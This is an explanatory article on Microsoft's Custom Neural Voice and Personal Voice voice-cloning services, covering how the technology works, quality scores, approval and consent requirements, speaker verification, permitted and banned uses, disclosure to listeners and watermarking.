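# Microsoft's Custom Neural Voice and Personal Voice: voice cloning by approval and consent

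## A custom voice service for approved customers, 2018 to 2021

Custom Neural Voice is a service on Azure, Microsoft's cloud-computing platform, that builds a synthetic copy of one person's voice from recordings of their speech. A customer can then submit any text and receive audio of the voice reading it. Microsoft opened the service in preview in 2019 and released it for production use in February 2021. A related feature, Personal Voice, followed in 2023 and needs only a few seconds of speech. Businesses use such voices for chatbots, telephone systems, audiobooks and animated characters.

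Microsoft offers both products only to customers who apply, describe their intended use and win approval, an arrangement it calls Limited Access. The person who supplies the voice, known as the voice talent, normally also has to record a statement of consent. These conditions exist because software that can make a brand's mascot say any sentence can also imitate the voice of someone who never agreed to it.

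### How text becomes speech

Text to speech, which converts writing into audio, is much older than today's neural networks and sounded mechanical for most of its history. Microsoft attributed this to problems with prosody, the pattern of stress and intonation in speech. Older systems used one model to analyse the language and another to predict the sound, and the resulting voice could be muffled and buzzy. A neural system learns prosody and pronunciation together from recordings of people talking.

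Custom Neural Voice works in three stages, which Liao (2021) described in *Build a natural custom voice for your brand* when Microsoft launched the service. A text analyzer first converts text into a sequence of phonemes, the basic sounds that distinguish one word from another, such as the "b" and "p" of "bat" and "pat". In "They record a record", the analyzer must assign different phonemes to the verb and the noun, although they are spelled the same.

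The phonemes then pass to an acoustic model, a neural network that predicts how long each sound lasts, where the pitch rises or falls, which syllables carry stress, and what timbre the voice has. The model produces a numerical description of speech, which a second network, the vocoder, turns into a sound wave. Together, the two networks have about 50 layers, according to Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?*, a feature article that accompanied the launch.

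This design was standard for the field. *A Survey on Neural Speech Synthesis* (Tan, Qin and colleagues, 2021) names text analysis, acoustic models and vocoders as the key components of neural text to speech. Microsoft could restrict its own product, but the basic design was public knowledge.

### Training on one speaker

Liao said that traditional systems needed at least 10,000 recorded lines to produce a fluent voice and sounded robotic with fewer. Microsoft reduced that number by starting with a base model that had learned from many speakers how sounds combine in human speech. Further training on the voice talent's recordings, known as fine-tuning, shifted the model towards that person's timbre and manner of speaking. Liao said that preparing the data took a tenth of the effort it had before.

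Engineers building a custom voice have to choose how much of the base model to change. *AdaSpeech* (2021), a research paper on custom voices, compared the options by adapting a many-speaker model to new speakers and having people rate the results. Retraining the whole decoder, a large part of the network, meant storing too many new parameters for every customer's voice. Changing only the speaker embedding, a short list of numbers that represents the speaker, took little storage. But listeners found the resulting speech less natural and less like the original speaker than speech from the paper's own method, which changes slightly more of the network. Adaptation was also harder when the new recordings came from a different collection than the base model's, with different acoustic conditions.

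To train a custom voice on Azure in 2021, a customer needed 300 to 2,000 recorded sentences or short phrases, or about 30 minutes to 3 hours of speech (Adeogba, 2021, *How to Create a Custom Neural Voice*). Training required at least 300, and Adeogba recommended 2,000 for a voice that would go into a product. Microsoft's current documentation still sets the minimum at 300.

Recording three hours of usable speech takes far longer than three hours. Adeogba advised customers to plan for about 100 lines an hour, in studio sessions of two or three hours with at least a day off between them. At that pace, 2,000 lines take 20 hours, or seven to ten sessions over at least roughly two weeks. The script might be half general sentences and half phrases from the customer's business. The actor has to keep volume, pitch and speaking rate steady across sessions, and the written script has to match the actor's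 words exactly.

The customer then uploads the recordings, the transcripts and the actor's spoken consent, and trains the model. After listening to test samples, the customer deploys the voice so that an app or website can request speech from it. The customer can later adjust pitch, speed or pronunciation by adding markup to the text, without making a new recording.

The amount of speech required probably gave private individuals some incidental protection, since few of them had half an hour of clean recordings in circulation, but it did not protect broadcasters or politicians.

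### Measuring the quality of a voice

Whether a voice sounds natural is a matter of human judgement, so developers ask listeners. Participants hear recordings of people and synthetic speech and rate both on a five-point scale, considering sound quality, pronunciation, speaking rate and articulation, as Microsoft describes the procedure. The average of the ratings is the mean opinion score, or MOS. The MOS gap is the distance between the two averages:

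MOS gap = MOS of the human recordings − MOS of the synthetic speech

Similarity MOS (SMOS) measures how much the synthetic voice sounds like the voice talent, rather than how natural it sounds. Judges hear pairs of clips, one synthetic and one from the talent's original recordings, and rate from 1 to 5 whether the same person is speaking in both. Intelligibility is the percentage of words in the synthetic speech that judges can understand.

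In its transparency note on text to speech, which explains the product's abilities and limits to customers, Microsoft recommends the following scores and test sizes.

| Measure | Recommended score | Recommended test |
|---|---|---|
| MOS | Above 4.0 | More than 30 synthetic clips |
| MOS gap | Below 0.5 | More than 10 human and 30 synthetic clips, with more than 20 judges for each |
| SMOS | Above 4.0 (above 3.5 in a secondary language) | More than 40 pairs, with more than 20 judges for each |
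| Intelligibility | Above 98% | More than 60 synthetic clips, with more than 10 judges for each |

Suppose judges give the voice talent's own recordings an average score of 4.6 and the synthetic voice 4.2. The gap is 0.4, which is within the limit. If a noisy studio lowers the score for the human recordings to 3.9 and the synthetic voice scores 3.6, the gap shrinks to 0.3 even though the synthetic voice is worse. This is why a customer must also meet a separate minimum for MOS. To meet the intelligibility threshold, judges must understand at least 981 words in a test of 1,000.

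All these figures are targets for customers who test their own voices, not published results. In the same document, Microsoft calls its service's speech high-quality and natural-sounding but gives no scores for any voice. MOS can also miss small differences between two systems because listeners do not hear them side by side. Microsoft's researchers use paired comparisons when they need a finer measure.

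SMOS is especially relevant to misuse because it measures the likeness that a customer is paying for and an impersonator would also want. A score above 4.0 means that listeners, on average, lean clearly towards believing that the copy and the original are the same person.

### From the first neural voices to a restricted launch

Microsoft demonstrated its neural text to speech at its Ignite conference in Orlando in autumn 2018. An improved preview followed later that year, as InfoQ's *Microsoft Previews Neural Network Text-To-Speech Capabilities* (2018) reported. It came with two prebuilt English voices, Jessa and Guy. By Microsoft's figures, the software could now generate a second of audio in under 50 milliseconds, fast enough for live conversation. The company had also promised tools for businesses that wanted their own branded voices.

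Those tools became Custom Neural Voice. Liao dates the preview to September 2019, but a public notice from Microsoft, *Azure Cognitive Services capabilities are now in preview* (2019), is dated 4 November.

In the same period Microsoft was setting up an internal system for reviewing risky uses of AI. Eric Horvitz, later the company's chief scientific officer, and its president, Brad Smith, had founded an advisory committee on AI ethics in 2016, and the committee helped to form an Office of Responsible AI in 2019, according to Horvitz's page on the *Aether Committee*. Employees must report a proposed use to that office if it meets the criteria for a "sensitive use". Staff sort and review the cases, and deliberate longer when there is no precedent. Microsoft counted more than two hundred such reviews in roughly a year and a half from July 2019. A review could end in refusal. In 2018, before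 that count began, the company had ruled out real-time facial recognition on body-worn cameras for a Californian police department.

*AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance* (Horvitz, 2022) lists three grounds for a sensitive-uses review: a risk of physical or psychological injury, a serious effect on someone's legal position or life opportunities, and a threat to human rights. A cloned voice could plausibly meet more than one of them. According to Horvitz's slides, Microsoft looked at synthetic voices and found "new kinds of fraud, impersonation, deception", and a need for policies that would restrict some uses while allowing acceptable ones. A sensitive-uses review of Custom Neural Voice followed.

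The product went ahead, and the review led to what Microsoft (2022) called a layered control framework. The company limited who could buy the service, defined the acceptable uses in advance, and added technical checks that the speaker was taking part. It said it was worried that customers might impersonate speakers and deceive listeners. Microsoft later applied similar controls to facial recognition, so the voice service became something of a model for the company's other sensitive products.

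The restrictions were in force when Custom Neural Voice reached "general availability" in February 2021. Microsoft used the term to mean that the service was ready for production and available in more Azure regions. It said outright that the term did not mean availability to the general public, which is the usual meaning in the software trade. Applicants still needed approval for their particular use, and their contracts required them to get the voice talent's consent and to tell listeners that the voice was synthetic. Liao cited the spread of harmful deepfakes (fabricated audio or video of real people) as one reason for the limits. Developers who did not want to apply could choose from more than 200 prebuilt voices.

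### What the early customers built

The most elaborate of the early projects was a life-size Bugs Bunny in an AT&T store in Dallas, meant to show off the company's 5G network. The character greeted visitors by name, asked them to help find golden carrots hidden around the store, and answered them in real time. According to Microsoft, an approved Bugs Bunny actor recorded about 2,000 phrases and lines for the voice, and a team from Warner Bros., which owns the character, worked with Microsoft on successive versions until the inflections were right.

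Progressive, an American insurer, copied the voice of Flo, the saleswoman Stephanie Courtney had played in its television advertisements since 2008. The company already ran a text chatbot as Flo on Facebook Messenger, using Azure software, and added the voice so that customers could talk to the character.

Duolingo, which makes a language-learning app, used the service for nine fictional characters. Lily, a deadpan teenager, spoke English and Spanish by the end of 2020, and Junior, a precocious boy, spoke English. The company planned for all nine to speak five languages. Its chief technology officer, Severin Hacker, told Microsoft that learners needed to hear authentic voices and accents.

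Swisscom, Switzerland's largest telecoms company, needed a voice assistant for its television boxes that worked in French, Italian, English and German, sometimes for a German speaker looking for a French film. According to Microsoft's *Swisscom uses Azure to drive innovation, market leadership with multilingual voice assistant* (2020), the company built the assistant in under nine months and could add features without calling the actors back to the studio. The podcast episode *Hey Swisscom Custom Voice Assistant Launch Journey* (2020) gives November 2019 as the date the assistant went on sale, so work on it must have begun before the preview opened.

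These accounts come largely from Microsoft and its customers, who had an interest in presenting the projects as successes, and they include no listening tests. They do show what kind of use Microsoft was approving. Bugs Bunny, Flo and Lily are fictional, and Swisscom's assistant is a brand persona, so a listener is unlikely to mistake any of them for a real person making a real statement. Microsoft made the same point about Bugs Bunny. That mistake was more plausible with a project in Beijing, where the Hongdandan centre for visually impaired people produced audiobooks in the voice of Lina, one of its trainers, whom many blind listeners in China already knew.

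### Reactions in 2021

Press coverage of the launch was both admiring and uneasy. Windows Central's *From Bugs Bunny to Flo from Progressive* mentioned an earlier Microsoft patent for similar technology, which had made news because the technology could produce chatbots of dead people.

Others disagreed about what the service would mean for actors' livelihoods. Wright (2021), in *Digital speech gets neural overhaul*, opened by saying that voiceover actors and radio presenters need not apply. VentureBeat (2021) was more hopeful. It suggested that a synthetic voice could spare actors tedious sessions re-recording changed or botched lines, leaving them free for creative work while they collected residuals, the payments for repeated use of a performance. The outcome depends mostly on the contract between actor and customer. Microsoft required the actor's permission, but permission alone does not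 guarantee payment for each use.

Fraud was the larger worry. In *Microsoft's Voice Mimicking Achievement Takes Natural Language Generation to New Levels*, the analyst Bhattacharyya (2021) accepted that Microsoft had taken the danger seriously, noting that it required approval for every application and checked for consent. But if Microsoft could build such a system, others were probably close behind, including companies and individuals without comparable principles, so Bhattacharyya concluded that the technology needed regulation.

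Competitors were already selling custom voices. *Microsoft Debuts Synthetic Speech Platform ‘Custom Neural Voice’* (Schwartz, 2021) listed Amazon, Google and several start-ups. Amazon's Brand Voice service had produced a Colonel Sanders voice for the restaurant chain KFC. Resemble AI, one of the start-ups, had just released a tool that let people make an artificial voice at home from recorded audio. An applicant whom Microsoft refused could therefore still try another supplier.

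## Rules on approval, consent and disclosure, 2022 to 2026

In June 2022 Microsoft published its Responsible AI Standard, the internal rules its teams follow when they build AI systems. On Microsoft's blog, Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, used Custom Neural Voice and its layered controls as an example of the rules in practice. She argued that the law had not caught up with the risks of AI and that Microsoft had a responsibility to act in the meantime. The company would now offer facial recognition on similar terms, only for a short list of uses and only to partners and "managed" customers, meaning organisations that work directly with its account teams.

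Companies that already had custom voices also had to apply under the new Limited Access policy, even if they had won approval before. According to Microsoft, a customer using the service on 21 June 2022 could continue until 30 June 2023, but needed a newly approved application to use it after that date.

### Applying for access

Only managed customers are eligible. An applicant fills in a registration form and gives an email address at its organisation; Microsoft rejects forms with personal addresses. If an organisation is unsure whether it is a managed customer, it can send the form and Microsoft will check. Microsoft does not currently accept requests to become a managed customer, but it invites others to apply in case it later has an eligibility programme for them.

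Applicants select their intended use from a list on the application form. They can suggest an unlisted use through a feedback page, but cannot get approval for it. Microsoft normally replies within 5 to 10 business days, and approval covers only the selected use. Microsoft may later ask customers to confirm their details again.

After this step, Microsoft knows which organisation it is dealing with and what that organisation intends to do. Because it does not know what the customer's staff will later type into the system, it relies on the contract and its rules of conduct to govern that use.

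A business still needs approval to use a custom voice in another Microsoft product. In August 2026 Microsoft announced that businesses could give a custom voice to the automated telephone agents in its customer-service software. Microsoft's *Dynamics 365 Contact Center* (2026) lists Limited Access approval and the voice talent's explicit consent among the things a business must obtain first.

### The consent statement

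Microsoft makes the customer responsible for obtaining every necessary permission from the voice talent. The customer and the talent decide between themselves on payment, the length of the agreement and the kinds of script the voice may read.

Microsoft does require one recording, in which the talent reads a set statement in the same language as the training recordings. In the English version, speakers give their full name and say they are "aware that recordings of my voice will be used by" a named company "to create and use a synthetic version of my voice". That company must be the customer that owns the Azure account, so a statement made for one firm should not be valid for another.

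According to Microsoft's *Add voice talent consent to the professional voice project*, the customer uploads the recording and enters the names of the talent and the company, which must match the names in the audio. Customers who do this through Microsoft's programming interface cannot change either name afterwards. In Speech Studio, Microsoft's web tool for building voices, the customer also describes the planned voice, and the description must match the original application.

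The statement is a weak form of consent. Microsoft treats the recording as explicit consent, although speakers declare that they are aware of the plan without saying that they agree to it. The statement doesn't cover payment, time limits or what the voice may be made to say. An actor could read it truthfully without knowing that a games company planned to use the voice in ten sequels.

### Matching the voices

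Microsoft can use speech recognition to convert the statement to text and compare it with the required wording. It can then use speaker verification to test whether the person who read the statement is also the speaker in the training recordings.

The software compares the recorded statement with randomly chosen training audio by computing a voice signature for each, a list of numbers that represents the characteristics of the speaker's voice. Microsoft looks for a match with "reasonable confidence" but gives no error rate for that standard. It may require the check before a customer trains a voice and again before retraining.

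If a fraudster collected an hour of a radio presenter's broadcasts and read the consent statement in their own voice, the statement would pass the text check, but its voice signature should differ from that of the broadcasts. The fraudster would have to persuade the presenter to read the statement, or fake the presenter's voice well enough to fool the software. Random sampling might miss a few clips from a second speaker in a large set of recordings, but so few would probably have little effect on the finished voice.

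A match is good evidence that the presenter took part, but it doesn't show whether the presenter understood the contract, felt free to refuse or received a fair fee.

After passing these checks, the customer can train the voice, which takes roughly 20 to 40 hours of computing time, and then deploy it.

### What Microsoft keeps

The voice signature is biometric data. Microsoft uses it to verify speakers and, where necessary, to investigate misuse, and commits to keeping it only for as long as verification takes. The company keeps the recorded statement and the talent's profile longer, for as long as it considers necessary to protect the security and integrity of the service.

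Microsoft may also keep its own copy of the finished voice model on the same terms, although only the customer has the right to use the voice commercially. The training recordings are stored in Azure by default. The customer can delete them or keep them in storage it manages itself, and Microsoft does not use them to train or improve its own voices. If an actor falls out with a customer, deleting the recordings may therefore not remove every copy of the voice.

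### A trial without an application

People who want to hear a copy of their own voice can make one without applying. In Microsoft's *Custom voice lite*, a cut-down version for demonstrations, the user reads 20 to 50 sentences into a microphone. Training takes less than an hour of computing time, and the user then listens to 20 samples of the voice, which is of moderate quality.

In the trial version, Microsoft chooses the sentences that the user records and the sentences that the cloned voice reads. This makes it hard to use another person's old recordings and prevents the user from making the voice say anything else. To deploy the voice, the user must apply for full access and the speaker must record the consent statement. Otherwise, Microsoft deletes the recordings and the voice within 90 days. The trial lets a company judge whether a studio session would be worth the money, but it has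 little practical use without full access.

### Approved uses and bans

Microsoft approves nine kinds of use for Custom Neural Voice and prohibits all others. In five of them, the voice must belong to a fictional character or brand persona, though a real actor supplies the recordings.

| Approved use | Condition on the voice |
|---|---|
| Teaching material, simulations and guided museum tours | Fictional character or brand |
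| Entertainment, including games, films, podcasts and audiobooks | Fictional character or brand |
| Marketing and advertising | Fictional character or brand |
| Public information, such as traffic, weather and venue announcements, but not journalism | Fictional character or brand |
| Virtual assistants and chatbots | Fictional character or brand |
| Self-authored content | The voice talent must have written the text |
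| Audio description, narration and help for people with speech impairments | May be a character, but need not be |
| Telephone and call-centre systems | May be a character, but need not be |
| Translation of conversations and recorded media | None listed |

Like the early projects, the list mostly covers invented characters. Where the voice belongs to a recognisable person, as in self-authored content, Microsoft limits it to that person's own words. This is sensible because most of the harm in impersonation comes from attributing words to people who never chose them.

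Microsoft's rules of conduct apply in addition to the list. In February 2025 the company replaced its separate codes for speech, facial recognition and generative AI with a single code for all its business AI services. According to Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025), it also wanted customers to understand that they could not engage in practices the European Union's AI Act prohibits, such as social scoring.

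Under its current code, Microsoft forbids customers to impersonate anyone without "explicit and valid consent". They may not use its services for deception, false advertising, or romantic or erotic chatbots. They also need a person's explicit consent before building a chatbot in that person's likeness. Customers may not simulate the voices or images of politicians or government officials, "even with their consent".

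The ban on politicians' voices was already in Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Speech text to speech*, which the general code replaced. The older code also barred customers from using a synthetic voice to lend authority to financial, health, legal, political or spiritual content, even if the content was true, and from using one for any unsolicited calls. The general code has no equivalent of the rule on authority, and it mentions unsolicited calls only as a means of deceiving or harmfully manipulating people.

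The penalty also became more flexible. The speech code said that customers who violated the terms "will lose access". Under the general code, customers that Microsoft judges to be in breach "may" lose access, at the company's sole discretion. This lets Microsoft treat an honest mistake differently from a fraud, but makes the consequences harder for outsiders to predict.

### Telling listeners that a voice is synthetic

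Microsoft requires disclosure to protect listeners, in addition to the consent that protects speakers. Customers must make the synthetic nature of a voice clear enough that people are unlikely to believe they are hearing a real person. Sarah Bird, then responsible AI lead for Azure's Cognitive Services, said at the 2021 launch that if the context did not make this obvious, the customer had to say so in a way that users would notice and that was "not buried in terms".

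Microsoft asks customers to assess whether their product calls for high or low disclosure. For high disclosure, Microsoft's *Disclosure design patterns for synthetic voices* recommends at least one explicit statement, supported by subtler cues from the start. Under the same guidance, a low-disclosure product may need only a minimal statement, or none.

The plainest way to disclose a synthetic voice is a spoken introduction before it starts. The voice actor can give the introduction in the first person, explaining that listeners are about to hear a synthetic copy. Microsoft recommends this particularly for products that require high disclosure and are used by voice alone, because their users would not see a notice on a screen. Where people press a button to hear an article, a byline beside the player can identify the voice as synthetic and link to an explanation.

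Subtler cues include a short musical sound, a pattern of lights or an avatar that does not look too human. People must learn to associate these cues with the digital assistant, for example by hearing the same chime before it speaks, so the cues are weak protection for someone who hears the voice only once.

If a product is mainly for young children, Microsoft advises the customer to inform the parents and encourage them to explain the voice to the child. For sensitive uses, the customer might keep the product locked until an adult answers a simple question to show they have read the notice. Products for blind people should use sound as well as text.

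Well-known voices can cause confusion, so when users can choose a celebrity's voice for an assistant, Microsoft suggests both a spoken and a visual introduction as they preview it. It also suggests using personal questions as a chance to remind users that they are talking to software. For example, a telephone agent should disclose this when a customer asks about its weekend.

All this advice concerns listeners who hear the voice inside the customer's product. If somebody records ten seconds of the audio and posts the clip elsewhere, people who hear it there won't get the introduction or the byline.

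### One museum, two requests

Suppose a city museum plans an audio guide with two synthetic voices. The curator's voice will read the curator's own essays about the collection, and the mayor's voice will welcome visitors at the entrance. Both have agreed.

A museum curator's essays, read in a synthetic version of the curator's own voice, fit the category of self-authored content. If the museum is a managed customer and Microsoft approves its application, the curator records the training sentences and the consent statement, and the software compares the voices in the two recordings. When a new painting arrives, the curator writes an essay, and the audio guide can read it in the curator's voice the same afternoon, without another studio session.

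If a colleague writes the essay instead, the approval no longer covers it. The museum could apply to make a guided tour, but Microsoft allows that use only for fictional voices, so an actor would have to play an invented character, such as a Victorian shopkeeper. If an outside firm runs the audio guide on its own Azure account, the curator has to name that firm in the statement, not the museum.

Visitors will listen through headphones, so the curator should introduce the voice aloud: "I'm the curator here, and you're listening to a synthetic version of my voice." A sign at the desk would help, but blind visitors would miss it.

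The mayor's part is not allowed, even though the mayor has consented and the welcome message is harmless. The museum would have a model of the mayor's voice, and anyone with access to its account could make that voice announce an evacuation or endorse a candidate. A flat ban also means Microsoft does not have to decide which political messages are harmless. Instead, the mayor can record the welcome in a minute or two.

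Microsoft's rules do not specify what happens when the curator retires. The museum and the curator need to agree in advance on whether the old essays stay in the guide and whether anyone may edit them.

### Who cannot get in

The most obvious complaint about Limited Access is that it excludes people with harmless plans. A self-published author who wants to narrate a memoir, or a small firm that wants its founder's voice on the telephone, has the kind of project that Microsoft approves but probably has no account team. Microsoft said explicitly that it was not offering individuals access for personal use to its custom avatar service, which makes video likenesses of people and has similar entry rules.

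Applicants may also wait to learn whether they are eligible. In *Custom Avatar*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, Amrutha M (2026) asked on 11 May about an unanswered application for the avatar service. A Microsoft moderator replied the same day that the request was probably still under review, which typically took one or two weeks. On 28 May a second moderator said the feature was open only to managed customers and suggested contacting the sales team. Knowing this before applying would have been more useful, though one case cannot show how common the problem is.

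Microsoft's general defence is that it needs to compare an applicant's plans with uses it has already judged acceptable, as Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech* reported in 2023. That is a good reason to ask for an application, but a weaker one to insist on an account team. An account team gives Microsoft a known organisation to contact and a relationship that the customer would not want to lose. But it reflects a commercial relationship, so requiring one can exclude a careful charity and admit a careless corporation.

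People without access to voice cloning can still use Microsoft's prebuilt voices, which now number more than 400 in over 140 languages and regional varieties. This largely resolves the complaint for a shop that just needs clear telephone announcements, but not for an author whose readers want to hear the author's own voice.

### Checking enforcement from outside

Refused applicants at least know they were refused, but the public has much less information. Microsoft began publishing annual reports on responsible AI in 2024, and in the first it listed "hold ourselves accountable" as one of its aims. For Custom Neural Voice, the most useful figures would be the numbers of applications, refusals and customers who lost access.

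The totals that Microsoft highlights do not show how often it turns down requests to copy someone's voice. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) counts more than 1,900 submissions for sensitive-uses review since 2019, including over 450 between July 2025 and June 2026. Microsoft's own teams submitted these projects for internal review, and nearly 30% of the recent ones were custom systems for particular customers. DIGIT, a technology news site, reported that 77% of the cases in 2024 concerned generative AI, including voice features in Microsoft's Copilot assistant.

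Microsoft's security response centre, whose portal also takes reports of Limited Access abuse, received over 11,000 submissions in 2025, and more than 600 became full AI safety or security cases. Microsoft sorts these cases by type of harm or security flaw, so the complaint figures also don't show whether any involved a custom voice.

Microsoft also has a limited view of what customers do. When an app requests speech in real time, Microsoft does not store the text or the resulting audio. This protects the privacy of people such as a patient whose messages the voice reads aloud, but it also means the company cannot review those requests later to check whether an approved audiobook voice was used for sales calls. For large batches of text, the files stay in Azure storage until the customer deletes them.

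Enforcement therefore depends heavily on someone noticing and reporting a problem, and a listener who believes the voice is a real person's has no reason to report it. Microsoft could publish annual counts of refusals and terminations without naming customers. This would not solve the problem, but it would show whether Microsoft ever uses the powers it has reserved.

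## Personal Voice: a copy from a few seconds of speech, 2023 to 2026

Microsoft announced Personal Voice, which does not require a recording studio, in preview at its Ignite conference on 15 November 2023. According to *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023), it could copy a voice within seconds from one minute of clean speech. As with Custom Neural Voice, customers had to apply and speakers had to record a consent statement. Personal Voice is for companies whose apps let each user copy their own voice, whereas a company that commissions a Custom Neural Voice usually wants one voice for its brand.

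### Copying a voice without training on it

Researchers call the method zero-shot voice cloning because the model was not trained on the speaker it copies. Developers first train one large model on speech from many people, and it learns how the same sentence differs from speaker to speaker, for instance in pitch, timbre and rhythm. When a new user supplies a sample, the software encodes the characteristics of that voice in a profile. The app then sends the profile and a text to the model, which generates speech with those characteristics.

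Adding a user requires no fine-tuning and doesn't change the model, so an app with a million users can serve them all with one model and a million profiles. Microsoft says a personal voice takes less than five seconds to create, compared with 20 to 40 hours of computing time for a Custom Neural Voice. The copy is probably a little worse than a fine-tuned voice. Microsoft describes personal voices as "natural" and fine-tuned ones as "highly natural", but doesn't quantify the difference.

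From a sample in English, the software can produce speech in the same voice in about 90 languages, and it automatically detects the language of each sentence. In Liao's example, one voice switches from English to Chinese to French in a single paragraph. This is convenient for dubbing, but people can also seem to say things they cannot check, in languages they don't understand.

### Why short samples put more weight on consent

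Custom Neural Voice needed half an hour of clean speech, but Personal Voice needs only a few seconds, about the length of a voicemail greeting or a clip from a wedding video. VALL-E, a research model Microsoft described in January 2023, had already needed only three seconds. Almost everyone has said that much in a recording that somebody else holds, so the length of the sample no longer protects people, and the consent check is the only safeguard left.

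A found clip still can't be used without a matching consent statement. A fraudster who can fake the statement with another cloning tool already has a working copy of the voice, so a second one adds little. The check is more useful against careless people, such as an employee who wants to give the office assistant the boss's voice as a joke, or a developer who would rather not ask 500 users for permission.

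### From Dragon to MAI-Voice-2

Microsoft replaced the underlying models several times. *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice* (Liao, 2024) announced the first upgrade in January 2024. According to Microsoft's *Use personal voice in your application*, customers could choose between two models, Dragon, which copied voices more closely, and Phoenix, which pronounced words more accurately and responded faster. Dragon would probably suit film dubbing better, and Phoenix would probably suit smart speakers.

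Personal Voice became generally available on 21 May 2024. Microsoft released DragonV2.1 in July 2025. *Personal Voice upgraded to v2.1 in Azure AI Speech* (Li, 2025) described it as more expressive, with better pronunciation. Neowin's *Microsoft's new AI voice model could be a deepfake game changer* pointed out that a more natural voice was also more useful for malicious purposes.

Customers gained a second family of models in 2026, built by the Microsoft AI division. MAI-Voice-1 arrived in April on Foundry, Microsoft's platform for building AI applications, and MAI-Voice-2 followed on 2 June.

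| Release | Date | Speech sample | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal Voice preview | November 2023 | 60 seconds | About 100, counting regional varieties |
| DragonV2.1 | July 2025 | A few seconds | About 100, counting regional varieties |
| MAI-Voice-1 | April 2026 | From 10 seconds | English |
| MAI-Voice-2 | June 2026 | 5 to 60 seconds | 15 |

The MAI models cover far fewer languages than Dragon. They cost $22 per million characters, so a novel of 500,000 characters would cost about $11 to read aloud.

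Neither model changed the access requirements. Developers still need Limited Access approval and the speaker's recorded consent, according to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026).

Microsoft also published listening tests for the new model, which it had not done for the early custom voices. Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026) reports that listeners comparing the model with human recordings in 11 languages preferred the synthetic speech 45.5% of the time and the human speech 44% of the time, with the rest ties. With 2,222 responses, a gap of 1.5 percentage points could easily be chance, but the result still means that listeners can't count on a synthetic voice sounding worse than a human one. People may prefer a clip they know is synthetic, so the test doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart. Microsoft AI says that the copies are indistinguishable from the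 speaker's own recordings, but it gives no figures for that comparison.

In the same announcement, the company says of its consent controls that "no unlicensed voice cloning is possible". This claim is too strong, because speaker verification will sometimes be wrong.

### What customers may do with a personal voice

In 2023 Microsoft permitted two uses of Personal Voice. A customer could put personal voices in a closed application, such as a smart speaker or a game, if it defined what the voice would say. The voice could not read "user-generated or open-ended content", and users could not publish or share the audio from the app. A customer could also dub films, television and other entertainment if it alone controlled the voice models and the results.

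These rules did not cover everything in the sales pitch. Liao also suggested live translation, in which people in a conversation would hear each other's real voices in their own language. A translated conversation would be too open-ended for the first category, and it is not entertainment. However, Liao invited customers with other ideas to write in.

By July 2025, Microsoft had added two more uses, video translation and business content. Business content covers product information, marketing and internal communications.

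The business category is surprisingly broad. Microsoft does not require the voice to belong to a fictional character or a brand, as it does for marketing with a Custom Neural Voice. A communications team could apparently write a chief executive's quarterly message and have a copy of the executive's voice read it to the staff, if the executive consents. Staff often write executives' messages for them, but employees who heard this one might reasonably assume that the chief executive had spoken the words.

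In May 2026 Microsoft was still restricting Personal Voice to limited uses and referring customers to the same document for the list. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-1 Model Card* (2026) makes the limits somewhat less clear, because it lists call centres, public announcements and authors reading their own books among the model's main uses. Some of these may be meant for the licensed, ready-made voices that come with the model, but the entry on books mentions a voice built from the author's own. A customer would be wise to follow the use named in its approval.

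### Translating a video without a recorded statement

Microsoft's video translation service extracts the dialogue from a video, transcribes and translates it, and dubs the video into another language. It can count the speakers and suggest a voice for each. The customer can edit the translation, choose ready-made voices or copies of the original speakers' voices, and have the lip movements adjusted to match the new speech.

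For this use, customers do not have to send Microsoft an additional audio consent for the people in the video, for a practical reason. Otherwise, the producer of a documentary with forty interviewees, some of whom the producer last met years ago, would have to ask each one to record a consent statement before releasing a German version.

The exception concerns what the customer sends to Microsoft. It does not give the customer permission to use anyone's voice, and the code of conduct still forbids impersonating people without their consent. Without a recorded statement, Microsoft has nothing to compare with the voices in the video, so it relies on the customer's word. The customer must keep sole control of the voice models and what they produce.

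The original video offers some protection, since it shows roughly what each person said and anyone who has both versions can compare them. That protection weakens once the customer starts editing the translation. If an interviewee says that a medicine "helped a little" and the Spanish version has the same voice say that it worked, few viewers will check the English.

Microsoft approves video translation for uses including advertisements, customer testimonials, staff training and travel videos. It also allows news after an additional review, although it excludes journalism from the public information that a Custom Neural Voice may read. Customers may not simulate politicians' voices even with consent, so a broadcaster translating a news programme would presumably have to give a politician a ready-made voice but could copy the reporter's voice.

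### Apps that copy their users' voices

Microsoft approves each business that offers Personal Voice to the public, but it has never dealt with the people who use the business's app, who may number in the thousands. In its speech code of conduct, Microsoft therefore required these businesses to build technical limits into their apps to keep users within the approved purpose, rather than rely on a warning in the terms of service.

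The businesses also had to make sure that users copied only their own voices. They had to have users read a script that changed each time, reject existing recordings, and give users a way to withdraw. The changing script is simple and fairly effective. If the app asks for a sentence about a green bicycle in Lisbon, an old voicemail is unlikely to contain it. But someone could still type the sentence into another cloning program and play the result into the microphone.

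Microsoft chose Haier, a Chinese maker of home appliances, as its example for the preview. Haier had already sold smart speakers with a Custom Neural Voice for its brand. With Personal Voice, its customers could copy their own voices, so that a family would hear one of its members speak through the speaker or the appliances. This fits the original rules well, because the audio stays in the home and an appliance needs only a limited set of phrases. The account comes from a Haier vice-president quoted in Microsoft's announcement and doesn't include the number of users.

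People who are losing their speech to illness might benefit more than anyone. Microsoft advises customers who work with people with speech disorders to allow breaks and extra sessions, and to let them alter the voice as they age or their tastes change. Contracts should settle who owns the voice, how long it may be used and how to delete it. Recording a few seconds of speech is much easier for such a person than recording 300 sentences, but they must still be able to read the consent statement aloud. Someone who has already lost their voice and has only old home videos could not do this, despite having an unusually good reason to want a copy. Microsoft approves aids for people with speech impairments as a use of Custom Neural Voice, but does not list them among the permitted uses of Personal Voice.

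### The watermark

Microsoft adds a watermark to all speech from Personal Voice. Listeners do not notice it, but software can detect it and identify both the service and the particular voice. If a copied voice turns up in a fraudulent advertisement, Microsoft could use the watermark to trace the customer responsible.

Cui, He and Zhao (2022) explained an earlier version of the watermark in *Introducing the watermark algorithm for synthetic voice identification*. Microsoft offered that version to Custom Neural Voice customers on request. Its designers had to balance how hard the watermark was to hear, how hard it was to destroy and how much information it could carry, because improving any one of these worsens the other two.

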